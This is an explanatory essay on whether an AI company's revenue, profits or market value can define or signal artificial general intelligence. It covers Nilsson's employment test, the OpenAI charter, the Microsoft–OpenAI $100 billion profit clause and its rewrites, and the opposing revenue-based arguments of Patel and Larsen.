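# Economic output as a test of general intelligence: whether revenue or market value can signal AGI

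## What it means to test for AGI by economic output

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks. *AGI*, a primer from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gives roughly this as the common definition but notes that sources differ. "General" distinguishes AGI from narrow systems, which perform well in only one kind of task. The classic example is Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, explains in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* that researchers adopted the term AGI around the early 2000s because they thought their field had drifted into training computers for single tasks.

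Researchers have tried to detect general intelligence in machines through conversation, exams and cognitive tests. Economic tests use paid work or money as the measure instead. The oldest version counts the jobs a machine can do. Later versions set financial thresholds. METR lists two of these, $100 billion in profits, from the dealings between OpenAI and Microsoft, and a 10% growth rate for the world economy, from Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella.

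All of these proposals link capability with earning power, which do not always go together. Capability is what a system can do when given the chance, whether or not anyone pays for it. Earning power is the money it brings in, or could bring in, through sales, wages saved or trading.

### The financial terms

Suppose a small company sells law firms an AI model that drafts contracts. Over one calendar year its customers pay it $60 million, and it spends $75 million on computing, staff and marketing. December is its best month, with $8 million in sales. In January an investor buys a tenth of the company's shares for $200 million.

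| Term | How to work it out | The example company |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | What customers pay over a period | $60 million for the year |
| Profit | Revenue minus costs | A loss of $15 million |
| Run rate | Recent revenue scaled up to a year, here December's sales times twelve | $96 million |
| Market value | The price of the whole company that the price of its shares implies | $2 billion |

All four figures come from one model with one level of capability. The market value is 33 times the revenue, and the profit is negative. The run rate is 60% higher than the year's actual sales because it projects the best month's sales over the next twelve months.

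This gap between run rate and actual revenue also occurs at large companies. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) collected the run rates announced by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. They were about $9 billion at the end of 2025, more than $30 billion in early April 2026 and more than $47 billion in May. Because monthly sales had been far lower a few months earlier, Anthropic had still taken in far less than $47 billion over any twelve months.

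### From the employment test to the OpenAI charter

The ability to do human work has been part of the idea of AGI from the beginning. Mark Gubrud, who introduced the term in a 1997 article on military technology, required among other things that AGI systems be usable in nearly any phase of industrial or military operations that would otherwise need a human mind.

In 2005, Nils Nilsson, one of the founding researchers of AI, proposed an "employment test" to replace the Turing test, which a machine passes if people who converse with it cannot tell it from a human. In the passage that the Foresight Institute reprints, a program passes Nilsson's test if it can do the jobs that people ordinarily do. Progress toward human-level AI is then the fraction of jobs on a list of these jobs that machines can do acceptably.

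In the lecture slides *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science*, Nilsson (2008) used America's Job Bank, a catalogue of job classifications, as the list of jobs that human-level AI should be able to do. Nilsson said it had more than 1,500 jobs and showed a sample that included financial examiner, paralegal, computer programmer, dishwasher, roofer's helper and marriage counselor. The list covers more than most current definitions of AGI, which leave out physical work. Nilsson expected colleagues to object that nobody would ever automate all of those jobs, and answered that humans do all of them, so human-level AI could hardly mean less.

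That answer leaves out the fact that no single human does all of these jobs. *What is AGI?*, a 2013 essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, concedes that this makes the test a little unfair, but argues that a general intelligence with near-perfect memory and no need for sleep should be able to train itself for each job in turn. The essay suggests fixing a list of economically important jobs, setting a vocational exam for each, and counting how many the system passes. For a truck driver, the system would take the written and driving exams for a US commercial license.

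Surveys of AI researchers have used the same idea with different thresholds. AI Impacts' *Müller and Bostrom AI Progress Poll* summarizes a 2012–13 poll that defined human-level machine intelligence as a machine that could "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) set a higher threshold, requiring machines to do "every task better and more cheaply than human workers". This added cost to the test, which depends on prices as well as on what machines can do.

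The best-known version is in OpenAI's 2018 charter, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Nilsson's test requires a system to do a job acceptably, whereas the charter requires it to outperform people and be highly autonomous. The charter also replaces the list of jobs with the phrase "economically valuable work", but gives no method for deciding what that includes. "Most" could refer to jobs, hours or wages, so a system that outperformed people in the lowest-paid 60% of jobs might meet the definition if "most" refers to jobs but not if it refers to wages.

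In *Do we already have AGI?*, Benjamin Todd reads OpenAI's charter as a hiring test, which an AI passes if employers would prefer it to a person for almost any job. That reading is sensible, but OpenAI has never published a procedure for applying the test. When OpenAI's chief executive restated its mission eight years after the charter, in *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), he kept the commitment to AGI that benefits all of humanity but did not include the charter's definition of AGI.

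### Ability and outcome

A system meets a criterion of ability if it could do the paid work, but it meets a criterion of outcome only once it has earned the money. The contract-drafting model may match a good lawyer on the day its makers finish training it, before it has earned any revenue.

As MIRI notes, Nilsson first wrote of machines performing jobs, but later said it was enough to test whether we have the capability to automate them, partly because many current jobs will disappear anyway, as buggy-whip making did. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) make the same choice in their principle "Focus on Potential, not Deployment", which appears in *Position: Levels of AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper that grades systems by depth and breadth of performance. They argue that if AGI required a certain level of actual labor substitution, then law, ethics and social acceptance would help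 decide whether a machine counted as intelligent. They see some of this problem in the OpenAI charter, because a system produces economic value only once somebody puts it to work.

*AGI is not a milestone*, a 2025 essay from AI as Normal Technology that expects AI to spread slowly through the economy, argues that outperforming people at most valuable work is a property of the state of the world. It calls testing for this property in a system alone in a laboratory a category error. It argues, for example, that no AI system can fill a medical researcher's job, whatever its capabilities, because society will not let AI systems run large experiments on people at their own discretion. The essay adds that the work people do also changes. Once machines take over a task, its price falls, and people move to tasks that machines do not yet do.

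The medical example supports a weaker conclusion than the one the essay draws. A system may be able to do a job that the law bars it from doing, and a vocational exam of the kind MIRI describes would detect at least part of that ability. The practical difficulty is harder to resolve, because feasibility is hard to establish without deployment, as Aguilera Briones (2026) observes in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, a study of how to settle claims that AGI has arrived. An exam can test whether a system can draft a contract, but it can test much less of what a lawyer does over a year of dealing with a difficult client. Ability is the better criterion in principle, but outcomes are often all anyone can observe, which is why discussions of AGI keep returning to money.

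### Definition, evidence and trigger

People put economic outcomes to three uses, and an objection to one may leave the others untouched.

AGI can be defined by an outcome, such as earning a certain sum of money. Under that definition, any system that earns the sum is AGI, even if it cannot plan a week's work.

Economic output can also serve as evidence of AGI. Here AGI keeps its ordinary meaning, parity with people across most cognitive tasks, and earnings make that parity more or less probable. How much depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of such earnings if the system is AGI divided by their probability if it is not. If a company with AGI had a 60% chance of reaching some revenue figure and a company without it had a 20% chance, the ratio is 3, and reaching the figure triples the odds that the company has AGI. If both had a 60% chance, the ratio is 1, and reaching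 the figure is not evidence either way, however large the figure is.

The third use is as a trigger in a contract, where reaching a set number starts or ends someone's rights. The parties may pick a profit figure because accountants can check it, even if they don't believe it measures intelligence. It is therefore more important for the trigger to be clear than for it to measure intelligence accurately. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) criticizes the reported $100 billion threshold for leaving unclear how an AGI is supposed to "generate" the profit and whether the AI itself must create new economic value. Two companies whose rights depend on the threshold need these questions settled, even if someone who uses profit as loose evidence does not.

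Aguilera Briones also distinguishes contractual triggers from definitions, and asks who wrote each one, who certifies that a system has met it, and who benefits from that decision. The charter's definition does poorly on these questions. OpenAI wrote it and can revise it internally, and it is loose enough that a firm can say AGI is far off when it wants to avoid regulation and close when it wants to raise capital.

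### The objection that economic value is not cognitive

Aguilera Briones also states the main conceptual objection, that economic value is not a cognitive property. A machine can displace a worker because it is cheap and easy to copy, without matching the worker's mind, and it can match human thinking in areas where nobody hires. *From Checklists to Clusters* (2025), a proposal for scoring AI systems on human cognitive abilities, argues that a generally intelligent system might be too slow or too expensive to sell, while a narrow system for drug discovery might have a huge economic impact. The paper concludes that economic measures are "orthogonal" to cognitive generality. Its examples don't support that conclusion, because they show only that neither economic value nor cognitive generality guarantees the other, and the two could still usually occur together.

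An economic test may also miss some parts of intelligence. Morris and colleagues name artistic creativity and emotional intelligence as parts that may have no well-defined economic value. They accept that markets measure some of this indirectly, through book sales or the success of a chief executive, but doubt that prices capture the whole range. The line between what counts as a job and what doesn't can also be arbitrary. Nilsson's list includes home health aides, who bathe and feed elderly patients, but a daughter who does the same for her father is not doing a job, although the task requires the same abilities.

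In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) argue that every definition of AGI contains a judgment about which abilities are worth having, because intelligence is a "thick" concept, one that both describes and evaluates. They group the charter with Nilsson's test and with Mustafa Suleyman's proposal to see whether an AI system can multiply a sum of money, and argue that defining AGI by economically valuable work assumes that other work is worth less. They object that companies and researchers tend to present this political choice as a technical matter. They do not object to the value judgment itself, since no definition avoids one.

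Those who accept the objection usually measure cognition directly. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), whose authors include the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio, tests specific cognitive abilities against those of a well-educated adult and describes its target as human-level AI, not "economy-level" AI. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, also bases its framework on human cognitive abilities.

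The objection is a strong argument against defining general intelligence by money, but a much weaker one against using money as evidence of it. The height of the mercury in a thermometer is not heat, but it still indicates temperature because heat reliably changes it and little else does. Whether earnings depend on capability in the same way is an empirical question that analyzing the word "intelligence" cannot settle.

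### The reply that work is what matters

Aguilera Briones criticizes the economic definition of AGI but presents the argument for it, which is that AGI matters because of its effect on work, and a definition in terms of work measures that effect directly. Even AI as Normal Technology grants that the world would be unmistakably different if AI outperformed everyone at most valuable work, and calls the charter's definition potentially very useful for anyone who studies impact.

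They can also point out that other tests have a poor record. In 1958 Allen Newell and colleagues wrote that a successful chess machine would seem to reach the core of human intellect, and in 1976 the mathematician I. J. Good thought that a program of grandmaster strength would bring machine ultra-intelligence very near. Machines went on to beat every human at chess but remained narrow, and MIRI recalls both predictions as a lesson in humility. Mitchell points out that exams can mislead too, since a machine that scores well on the bar exam may be unable to do what a person with the same score could. Once a benchmark becomes a target, developers can also train systems to beat it without making them useful.

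Paid work is harder to game in this way. It has no answer key to memorize, it includes situations that the developers did not foresee, and a law firm that receives bad contracts stops paying for them. But this defense fits Nilsson's version better than the later ones. His version requires breadth, because a machine cannot keep raising its share of 1,500 jobs by improving at only one of them. In a dollar total, $1 billion from one task counts the same as $1 billion from a thousand tasks.

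### The chain from capability to growth

Most arguments from money to AGI rely on some stretch of a single chain:

capability → paid tasks → revenue → profit → market value → growth

Factors other than capability affect every link. The contract-drafting model is used for paid tasks only if law firms trust its drafts and the rules of the profession allow them. Revenue from those tasks depends on price, which a rival with an equally good model can force down. Profit depends on what the company spends on computing and staff. Market value depends on what investors expect of later years and on their other options for investing. Growth, the last link, is measured across the whole economy and depends more on what the law firms do with the hours they save than on what shareholders think of the company.

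Inferring intelligence from money means working backwards along this chain and allowing for those other influences at each step. The company's market value might double in a year because its model became much better at drafting contracts, because its largest competitor went bankrupt, or because interest rates fell.

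## The Microsoft–OpenAI contract that tied AGI to $100 billion in profit

From 2019 until April 2026, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology depended partly on whether OpenAI had built AGI. In 2023 the two companies reportedly agreed to use about $100 billion in profit as the test for AGI. This is the best-known case of a contract using a financial threshold for AGI.

### The 2019 licence

In July 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI and supplied it with computing in exchange for access to its technology. OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", the phrase that opens Willison's (2026) timeline, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. Under that clause, OpenAI's board could decide that the company had reached AGI and then cut off Microsoft's access, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft is reportedly barred from building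 its own AGI until 2030*. The clause was meant to prevent one profit-driven company from having sole control of a technology that might change the world.

The wording became public in 2026, when the 36-page contract from 2019 was an exhibit in the trial of Musk v. Altman, the lawsuit in which Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, accused it of betraying its charitable mission. techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* gives the contract's definition of AGI, which is the same as the charter's except that it is singular instead of plural. The first version of the clause therefore contained no number and was as vague as the charter. OpenAI would interpret it, and stood to gain from the answer.

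### The profit test of 2023

Microsoft invested another $10 billion in 2023, and the companies revised their agreement. In December 2024 The Information, a technology news site, reported the new terms, based on documents OpenAI had given to investors. In the passage Willison reprints, OpenAI would reach AGI only when it had systems with "the ability to generate the maximum total profits" that its earliest investors, including Microsoft, could claim, a total of about $100 billion.

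The $100 billion figure was the return OpenAI had promised its early backers, not an estimate of what a generally intelligent machine would earn. Investors in OpenAI's for-profit arm could receive returns only up to a limit, and profits beyond that limit would go to the nonprofit that controlled it. If OpenAI had promised its early backers half as much, the contract's profit threshold for AGI would have been $50 billion.

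Evidence at the trial confirmed the scale of these promises. A January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board gave a target return of $92 billion on a total investment of $13 billion (Luciano-Adams, 2026, *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*). The target would rise with inflation and by a further 20% a year from 2025 until OpenAI met it, doubling in less than four years. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School who testified for Musk, said OpenAI needed $275 billion to repay all its investors under the 2023 agreement. "Maximum total profits" could thus mean very different sums, depending on whose returns it covered and in which year.

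The testimony supports the reporting on the money more than the wording, which comes from The Information. The trial was also a poor place to settle what the clause meant. The judge told the jury that the case was about broken promises, not technical matters. On the day of the closing arguments, The Information wrote that AGI was ever-present but "eluded direct discussion".

Accounts differ on how the profit test related to the older definition. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes a two-part test in which AI systems must outperform people at most commercially valuable work and also generate the returns. A later Decoder article describes a separate provision called "Sufficient AGI". Microsoft's exclusive rights would end under this provision if OpenAI's board determined that its AI could generate the maximum profits, even if it had not yet done so.

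Whether the profit threshold favored Microsoft or OpenAI depends on which account is right. If profit was an extra condition, the threshold protected Microsoft, because OpenAI's board could not have declared AGI without also showing that the money was within reach. It helped OpenAI if profit was a separate route, since the company could then have ended Microsoft's exclusivity with a very lucrative system that fell well short of the charter's definition. Microsoft had one safeguard in this second account: it had to approve the method by which OpenAI reached its finding.

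It is also unclear how much Microsoft would have lost if OpenAI had declared AGI. Musk's attorney told the court that the 2023 terms extended Microsoft's access to AGI, and a source told The Information that Microsoft would get everything OpenAI developed by 2030, whether or not it counted as AGI. If so, a declaration threatened Microsoft's exclusive position more than its access.

### Why the lawyers wanted a number

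Contracts that make large payments depend on an event work best when both sides can tell whether it has happened. Reuters' *OpenAI's AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* compares the AGI clause with catastrophe bonds, through which insurers pass the risk of hurricanes and floods to outside investors. Early bonds had opaque terms, and after a 2008 hurricane a reinsurer and its bondholders fought in court for five years over one bond's coverage. Newer bonds use triggers such as the wind speed at a given location. Similarly, companies that buy experimental drugs promise further payments if the US Food and Drug Administration approves the drug by a certain date.

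Past profit would be a verifiable trigger because accountants can check it. But the reported clause depended on the *ability* to generate profit, which has to be forecast. It resembles a catastrophe bond that pays out when someone judges that a storm could reach a certain wind speed.

Under the reported terms, OpenAI's board was responsible for making that forecast, using a method that Microsoft approved. The forecast also needs a time period. The Information's wording refers to total profits, but Thurrott's *Microsoft, OpenAI Tied AGI Metric to Profits, Not Intelligence*, written without access to the original article, assumes that it means $100 billion a year. With no time limit, the test is very easy to pass, since a product that reliably makes $1 billion a year will make $100 billion in a century.

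A profit forecast also depends on which costs are subtracted. A forecaster could subtract only the cost of running the present model, or also the cost of training the next one, and companies often publish adjusted profits that leave out some expenses. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft can make the forecast circular. OpenAI paid Microsoft about 20% of its revenue, and under the terms in force by late 2025 those payments would stop once OpenAI reached AGI. Leaving the payments out would raise the forecast profits and make a finding of AGI more likely, but OpenAI could leave them out only if it had already reached AGI.

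### Moving the date without changing the model

Suppose an AI company sells access to one model, which never changes. It takes in $50 billion a year, spends $25 billion on running the model and $15 billion on research, and keeps $10 billion as profit. Under its contract, it reaches AGI when its profits total $100 billion.

| What the company does | Yearly profit | Years to reach "AGI" |
|---|---|---|
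| Changes nothing | $10 billion | 10 |
| Raises prices by 10% and loses no customers | $15 billion | 6.7 |
| Adds advertising worth $10 billion after costs | $20 billion | 5 |
| Cuts research by $10 billion | $20 billion | 5 |
| Does all three | $35 billion | 2.9 |
| Cuts prices by 20% to match a rival, with the same sales volume | $0 | Never |

The model has the same abilities in every row. Cutting research is the oddest case, because it brings the contractual date of AGI forward by five years while making the company less likely ever to build a better model. If the test is the ability to earn the money, the company only has to persuade the other party that it could do these things, without doing any of them.

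A rising threshold can become unreachable just as arbitrarily. If the $100 billion grew by 20% a year, as Microsoft's target return did from 2025, even the company that took all three steps would never reach it. Its profits would total $175 billion after five years, when the threshold would be above $200 billion and rising by more than $40 billion a year.

### Who wanted AGI early and who wanted it late

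OpenAI had good reason to declare AGI early because, as Futurism explains, doing so would have ended Microsoft's exclusive rights and let OpenAI sell its products through other cloud companies. Futurism also cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI executives had discussed declaring AGI by releasing a coding agent better than an advanced human programmer. On its own, such an agent would be a weak basis for the claim, since programming is one occupation and OpenAI's charter defines AGI as outperforming humans at most economically valuable work.

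Microsoft was better off if OpenAI declared AGI late or never, and Fortune (2025) reported that the company feared an early declaration. The Wall Street Journal reported that the contract barred Microsoft from developing its own AGI until 2030, which left it with few alternatives. Microsoft gained leverage in 2025, when OpenAI needed its consent to restructure as a more conventional company. Microsoft withheld that consent while it tried to have the clause removed. The Decoder reports that one compromise under discussion was to replace AGI with "artificial superintelligence", which would have taken longer to reach.

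This dependence on Microsoft also gave OpenAI a reason to delay declaring AGI, since an early declaration would have started a fight with its largest outside investor and main supplier of computing. *Pathways to AGI* argues that such a threshold changes both companies' incentives even when the technology stays the same, and may reward delay, vagueness about capabilities and shifting definitions.

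The two chief executives' public views of AGI broadly matched their companies' interests. In 2025 Sam Altman of OpenAI suggested that AGI was within sight, while Satya Nadella of Microsoft dismissed self-awarded AGI milestones as "nonsensical benchmark hacking" and preferred his much harder test of 10% economic growth. Both may well have been sincere, but their opinions about when AGI would arrive were not good evidence while so much money depended on the answer. Altman's statements did not always fit the pattern. In August 2025 he called AGI "not a super useful term", according to The Decoder, and two months later OpenAI signed a new contract that relied on the term.

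### From the expert panel to the end of the clause

That contract, which OpenAI (2025) announced on October 28, took the final decision away from OpenAI's board. OpenAI would still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify the declaration. Once the panel did, OpenAI's revenue-share payments would end, and so would Microsoft's exclusive right to sell direct access to OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would also end then, or in 2030 if that came first. Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products through 2032, including any built after AGI. The contract also freed Microsoft to pursue AGI independently.

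The panel addressed the conflict of interest but not the vagueness. The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* points out that neither company said who would sit on the panel or what criteria it would use. Late in 2025, Altman said in a podcast that "we built AGI" and that the world had hardly noticed, but the payments to Microsoft continued because only a declaration verified by the panel could stop them.

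It is unclear whether the $100 billion test survived this change. On February 27, 2026, the two companies said in a joint statement that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining it remained the same, but the statement does not give the definition (OpenAI, 2026). The profit test may not have been able to continue in its old form. The October restructuring replaced the investors' limited claims on profit with ordinary shares, giving Microsoft 27% of the company. Ordinary shares have no profit cap, so the maximum profit that had defined the threshold no longer existed.

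On April 27, 2026, the companies changed the contract so that its terms no longer depended on AGI. OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft the same percentage of its revenue through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" (Microsoft, 2026). Microsoft's licence would run through 2032 but would no longer be exclusive. The immediate cause was that OpenAI wanted to offer its products on Amazon's cloud, which Microsoft thought might violate their contract, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*.

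AI Magazine's *OpenAI Caps Microsoft Revenue Share at US$38bn in New Deal* gives Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue as 20%, capped at $38 billion. PitchBook's *An Eye on OpenAI* (2026), an analysts' note, calculates that without the cap OpenAI could not break even before its infrastructure spending peaks. A profit test still in force in April 2026 would have become easier to meet when the contract changed, without any improvement in OpenAI's models.

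### Amazon's $35 billion condition

Microsoft's contract may not have been the only one with an AGI condition. Reuters' *Amazon's $50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI* (2026), citing The Information's sources, reports that Amazon was negotiating in February 2026 to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI. Of that, $35 billion would depend on OpenAI either reaching an AGI milestone or pursuing an initial public offering (IPO).

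Amazon's regulatory filings confirm the reported IPO condition but not the AGI one. GeekWire found that they list two events that would oblige Amazon to invest the remaining $35 billion before the commitment expires at the end of 2028: an IPO and a "Mandatory Funding Event", whose definition Amazon redacted. GeekWire takes Altman's remark that "We're not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached" as a sign that the redacted event is not AGI. But Altman was describing deals that end at AGI, and the reported condition would start a payment, so his remark does not rule it out.

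If the milestone is AGI, OpenAI had $35 billion to gain from reaching it early, but an IPO was an easier way to get the money. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had filed confidentially for an IPO by June 2026. After such a filing, a notice to Amazon is enough to start the process of meeting the IPO condition. Amazon could then owe the full amount without anyone having to decide what AGI is.

### Brockman's "AGI era"

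On September 3, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a model that can operate a computer and carry out professional work. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era" and that it would be reasonable to call Astra the first AGI model. Fortune (2026) reports that Brockman had once expected AGI to arrive all at once but now thought it had arrived gradually. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Axios, 2026) reports that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified.

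A reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration. Brockman replied that AGI no longer triggered anything in a contract and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a New Stack account quoted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026). Siegler concludes that AGI has become a marketing term. A year earlier, a formal declaration would have put a fifth of OpenAI's revenue at stake. In September 2026 Brockman no longer had that reason to exaggerate, although OpenAI had other reasons because it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Microsoft no longer had a reason to challenge the claim, and no panel would examine it.

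Brockman's judgement is hard to compare with the charter because most of OpenAI's launch evidence did not measure economically valuable work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports scores of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, 99.9% on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles and 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test. These results show very high capability, but they cover little of what people do for pay. Tech Trenches, a newsletter critical of the launch, notes that OpenAI published no score on GDPval, its own test of economically valuable tasks. Astra may well outperform people at most such work, but the evidence OpenAI published at launch does not show that it does.

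The profit test gives opposite answers depending on whether it requires profit already earned or only the ability to earn it. OpenAI had told investors in 2024 that it did not expect an annual profit until 2029, so Astra's release could not have counted as AGI under the first reading. Under the second, with no time limit, OpenAI might have passed before Astra existed. Investors had valued the company at $852 billion by the spring of 2026, and few of them would have paid that price without expecting it to eventually earn far more than $100 billion, though much of that profit would have to come from models OpenAI had not yet built.

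## What high or low earnings imply about intelligence

Low earnings are evidence against AGI if AGI would quickly earn a great deal, and high earnings are evidence for it if nothing less capable could earn as much. Someone can accept one of these assumptions and reject the other. For example, most good surgeons earn a lot, so a very low income is a reason to doubt that someone is a good surgeon, but most people with high incomes are not surgeons.

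### Patel's argument from low revenue

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, argues that the low revenue of AI companies shows how far their models are from AGI. Knowledge workers together earn tens of trillions of dollars a year. An AI that could do their jobs would be easier to bring into a company than a person, because it could read all of the company's messages and files within minutes and share what it learned with its other copies. It would also be less risky to hire, because employers can't easily tell good candidates from bad ones but could copy an AI that had already proved itself. Companies hire people all the time despite these difficulties, so Patel concludes that they would spend trillions of dollars a year on AGI. He attributes their much lower spending in 2025 to the models' limited abilities, and dismisses the usual alternative explanation,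 that new technology takes a long time to spread, as "cope" (a comforting excuse).

Patel borrows a comparison between AGI and immigrants from the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes. Skilled, experienced and enterprising immigrants find a place in the economy at once, and AGI would have the abilities that let them do so.

Patel thinks the main thing the models lack is the ability to learn on the job. He describes a dinner at which a biologist said that her work included looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that developers could easily train a model to do that. Patel thinks the researcher overlooked why human workers are valuable, which is that they can pick up such tasks from a few corrections. Each lab prepares its slides differently, and the biologist's next small task will be different again,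 so building a training program for each one would not be worth the cost.

Patel's estimate that revenue falls short by four orders of magnitude, a factor of 10,000, is too large. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026), a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, puts the combined revenue run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic at $30 billion at the start of 2026. If knowledge workers earn $30 trillion, the gap was a factor of 1,000, or three orders of magnitude. By August 2026 the combined run rate was $105 billion, and the gap had shrunk to a factor of about 290. Wages are also a demanding standard, since few customers would switch to an AI that cost as much as the people it replaced. If AGI sold for a tenth of those wages, the gap in August would have been a factor of about 29.

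Patel's argument still holds after the correction, because even a 29-fold gap is large. But if low revenue shows that models are far from matching human workers, then revenue that more than triples in eight months suggests that they are catching up quickly. Patel expected that by 2030 AI companies would be earning hundreds of billions of dollars but still not have AGI. If their revenue doubled again from the August level, OpenAI and Anthropic would reach that range, probably years before he expected.

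Patel's definition of AGI also makes the conclusion easier to reach. He suggests the ability to automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs completely, which is a much higher standard than matching people across most cognitive tasks. He writes that in 2020 he would have been certain that a model like Google's Gemini 3 could automate half of knowledge work. Since it could not, and AI companies were not earning trillions, he decided that his earlier idea of AGI had been too narrow. Raising the standard when revenue falls short is a sensible way to learn what jobs involve, but as a general rule it guarantees the conclusion that any system that fails to earn trillions is missing something, even if nobody can say what.

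### How much slow adoption can explain

Patel put his argument to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in a February 2026 interview, *Dario Amodei*. Amodei replied that the delays are real and do not all come from the models. A large company puts new software through legal review and security and compliance checks, sets it up for every employee, changes how people work and rewrites older programs that get in the way. He gave the example of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which individual developers and startups adopt many months before a large food company does.

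The example holds capability constant. Both kinds of customer can buy the same product on the same day, so something other than its ability must explain why the large company waits. But a delay of several months is too short to explain a 290-fold gap. Revenue would take about two and a half years to grow that much at tenfold growth a year, the rate Anthropic had sustained for three years, and about five years at threefold growth.

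Amodei expects revenue to lag behind very powerful AI by years. He told Patel that such AI, which he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center", could exist within one or two years, but that he was less sure how long the trillions in revenue would take to follow (Fortune, 2026). *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, a commentary on the interview, gives his estimate as three or four years at most. Anthropic's spending is some evidence that he believes this. The company has to order computing long before it knows what demand will be, and Amodei said that even a small error could ruin the company, so it was buying less than its larger competitors. The commentary suggests that Anthropic either wasn't confident enough to buy more or could not have financed it.

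In the same commentary, You and Bye reject Patel's "cope" argument outright. If slow adoption were only an excuse, they argue, companies would already be getting nearly everything they could from existing models, and revenue would soon stop growing if all work on new frontier models stopped today. They think it would almost certainly keep growing for a while. They also estimate that if OpenAI and Anthropic pass $300 billion a year in revenue by August 2027 and progress then stops for good, AI will still eventually become a trillion-dollar industry. That would mean slow adoption was holding revenue down by a factor of three or more, which is substantial but much less than 290. Their guess that people could automate most of today's digital white-collar tasks with early-2026 models, given ten years to adapt, implies a longer lag.

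The comparison with immigrants also has weaknesses. Even a skilled surgeon who moves to the United States can't operate right away, because the law first requires exams and usually years of supervised training. Unlike AI, immigrants can hold a license, sign a contract and answer in court for their mistakes, and employers trust them partly for those reasons. Immigrants also usually fill vacancies already designed for a person. A company that could add 10,000 AI workers overnight would have to reorganize before it had enough work for them.

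How long AGI should take to be adopted depends partly on what it resembles. *Big tech transitions are slow (with implications for AI)* compares it to agriculture, which took thousands of years to spread, and industry, which took centuries, and guesses that AI will take decades. A commenter replied that comparing AGI to new technology does suggest decades, but that comparing it to educated, enterprising immigrants suggests years. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* summarizes *AI as Normal Technology*'s stronger case for delay, that each round of AI progress has to wait until people have widely deployed the previous one. If so, slow adoption would hold back capability as well as revenue.

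Which comparison fits better depends on the AI. Companies often have to rebuild their work around current models because the models can't ask questions, remember the answers and adapt as a new employee does. As Patel says, the resulting delay is a sign of missing capability. Licensing and legal liability would delay AGI too, so delays from those causes don't show that a model lacks capability.

Amodei and Patel agreed that AGI had not yet arrived in February 2026, but they disagreed about how soon high revenue would follow once it did. The longer the expected delay, the longer low revenue has to last before it is strong evidence against AGI. A system that still earns little after five years on sale is probably not AGI, but low revenue is almost no evidence about a model released last month. For example, sales in the autumn of 2026 could not have shown that Brockman was wrong about GPT-6 Astra.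 If he was right, Patel's argument implies trillions of dollars in sales within a few years.

### Larsen's argument from rising revenue

In early 2026 Thomas Larsen, who writes for the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, set out an argument in the opposite direction. It has two premises:

1. Anthropic's revenue had grown tenfold a year for three years, reaching about $10 billion at the end of 2025, and might continue at that rate.
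2. When AGI arrives, the leading AI company will be earning between $100 billion and $10 trillion a year.

If both premises are true, AGI arrives between the end of 2026, when Anthropic would reach $100 billion, and the end of 2028, when it would reach $10 trillion. Larsen took the argument seriously but had doubts about the first premise because he thought growth would probably slow.

Larsen used "AGI" to mean AI whose removal would slow AI research more than removing the human researchers would. This definition covers only one field, so a system could meet it before matching people across most cognitive tasks, but he thought the argument would work for most reasonable definitions.

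Larsen bases his upper revenue limit on an economic argument. If one company earned $10 trillion, close to a tenth of world output, the AI industry as a whole would probably earn at least half of current world output, and it is hard to see how it could do that without AGI. He chose the lower limit because he thought AGI was unlikely in 2026. He used the growth trend to convert that judgement into a dollar figure and then back into a date, so the lower limit gives no independent reason to rule out AGI before the end of 2026.

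The growth rate affects the forecast even more than the revenue limits do. The table starts from $10 billion at the end of 2025.

| Growth per year | Reaches $100 billion | Reaches $10 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Tenfold | End of 2026 | End of 2028 |
| Fivefold | Mid-2027 | Spring 2030 |
| Threefold | Early 2028 | Spring 2032 |
| Twofold | Spring 2029 | End of 2035 |

Larsen's estimate of how much AGI would earn is uncertain by a factor of 100. If earnings grow tenfold a year, that uncertainty changes when they would reach the AGI level by only two years, compared with more than six if they double each year.

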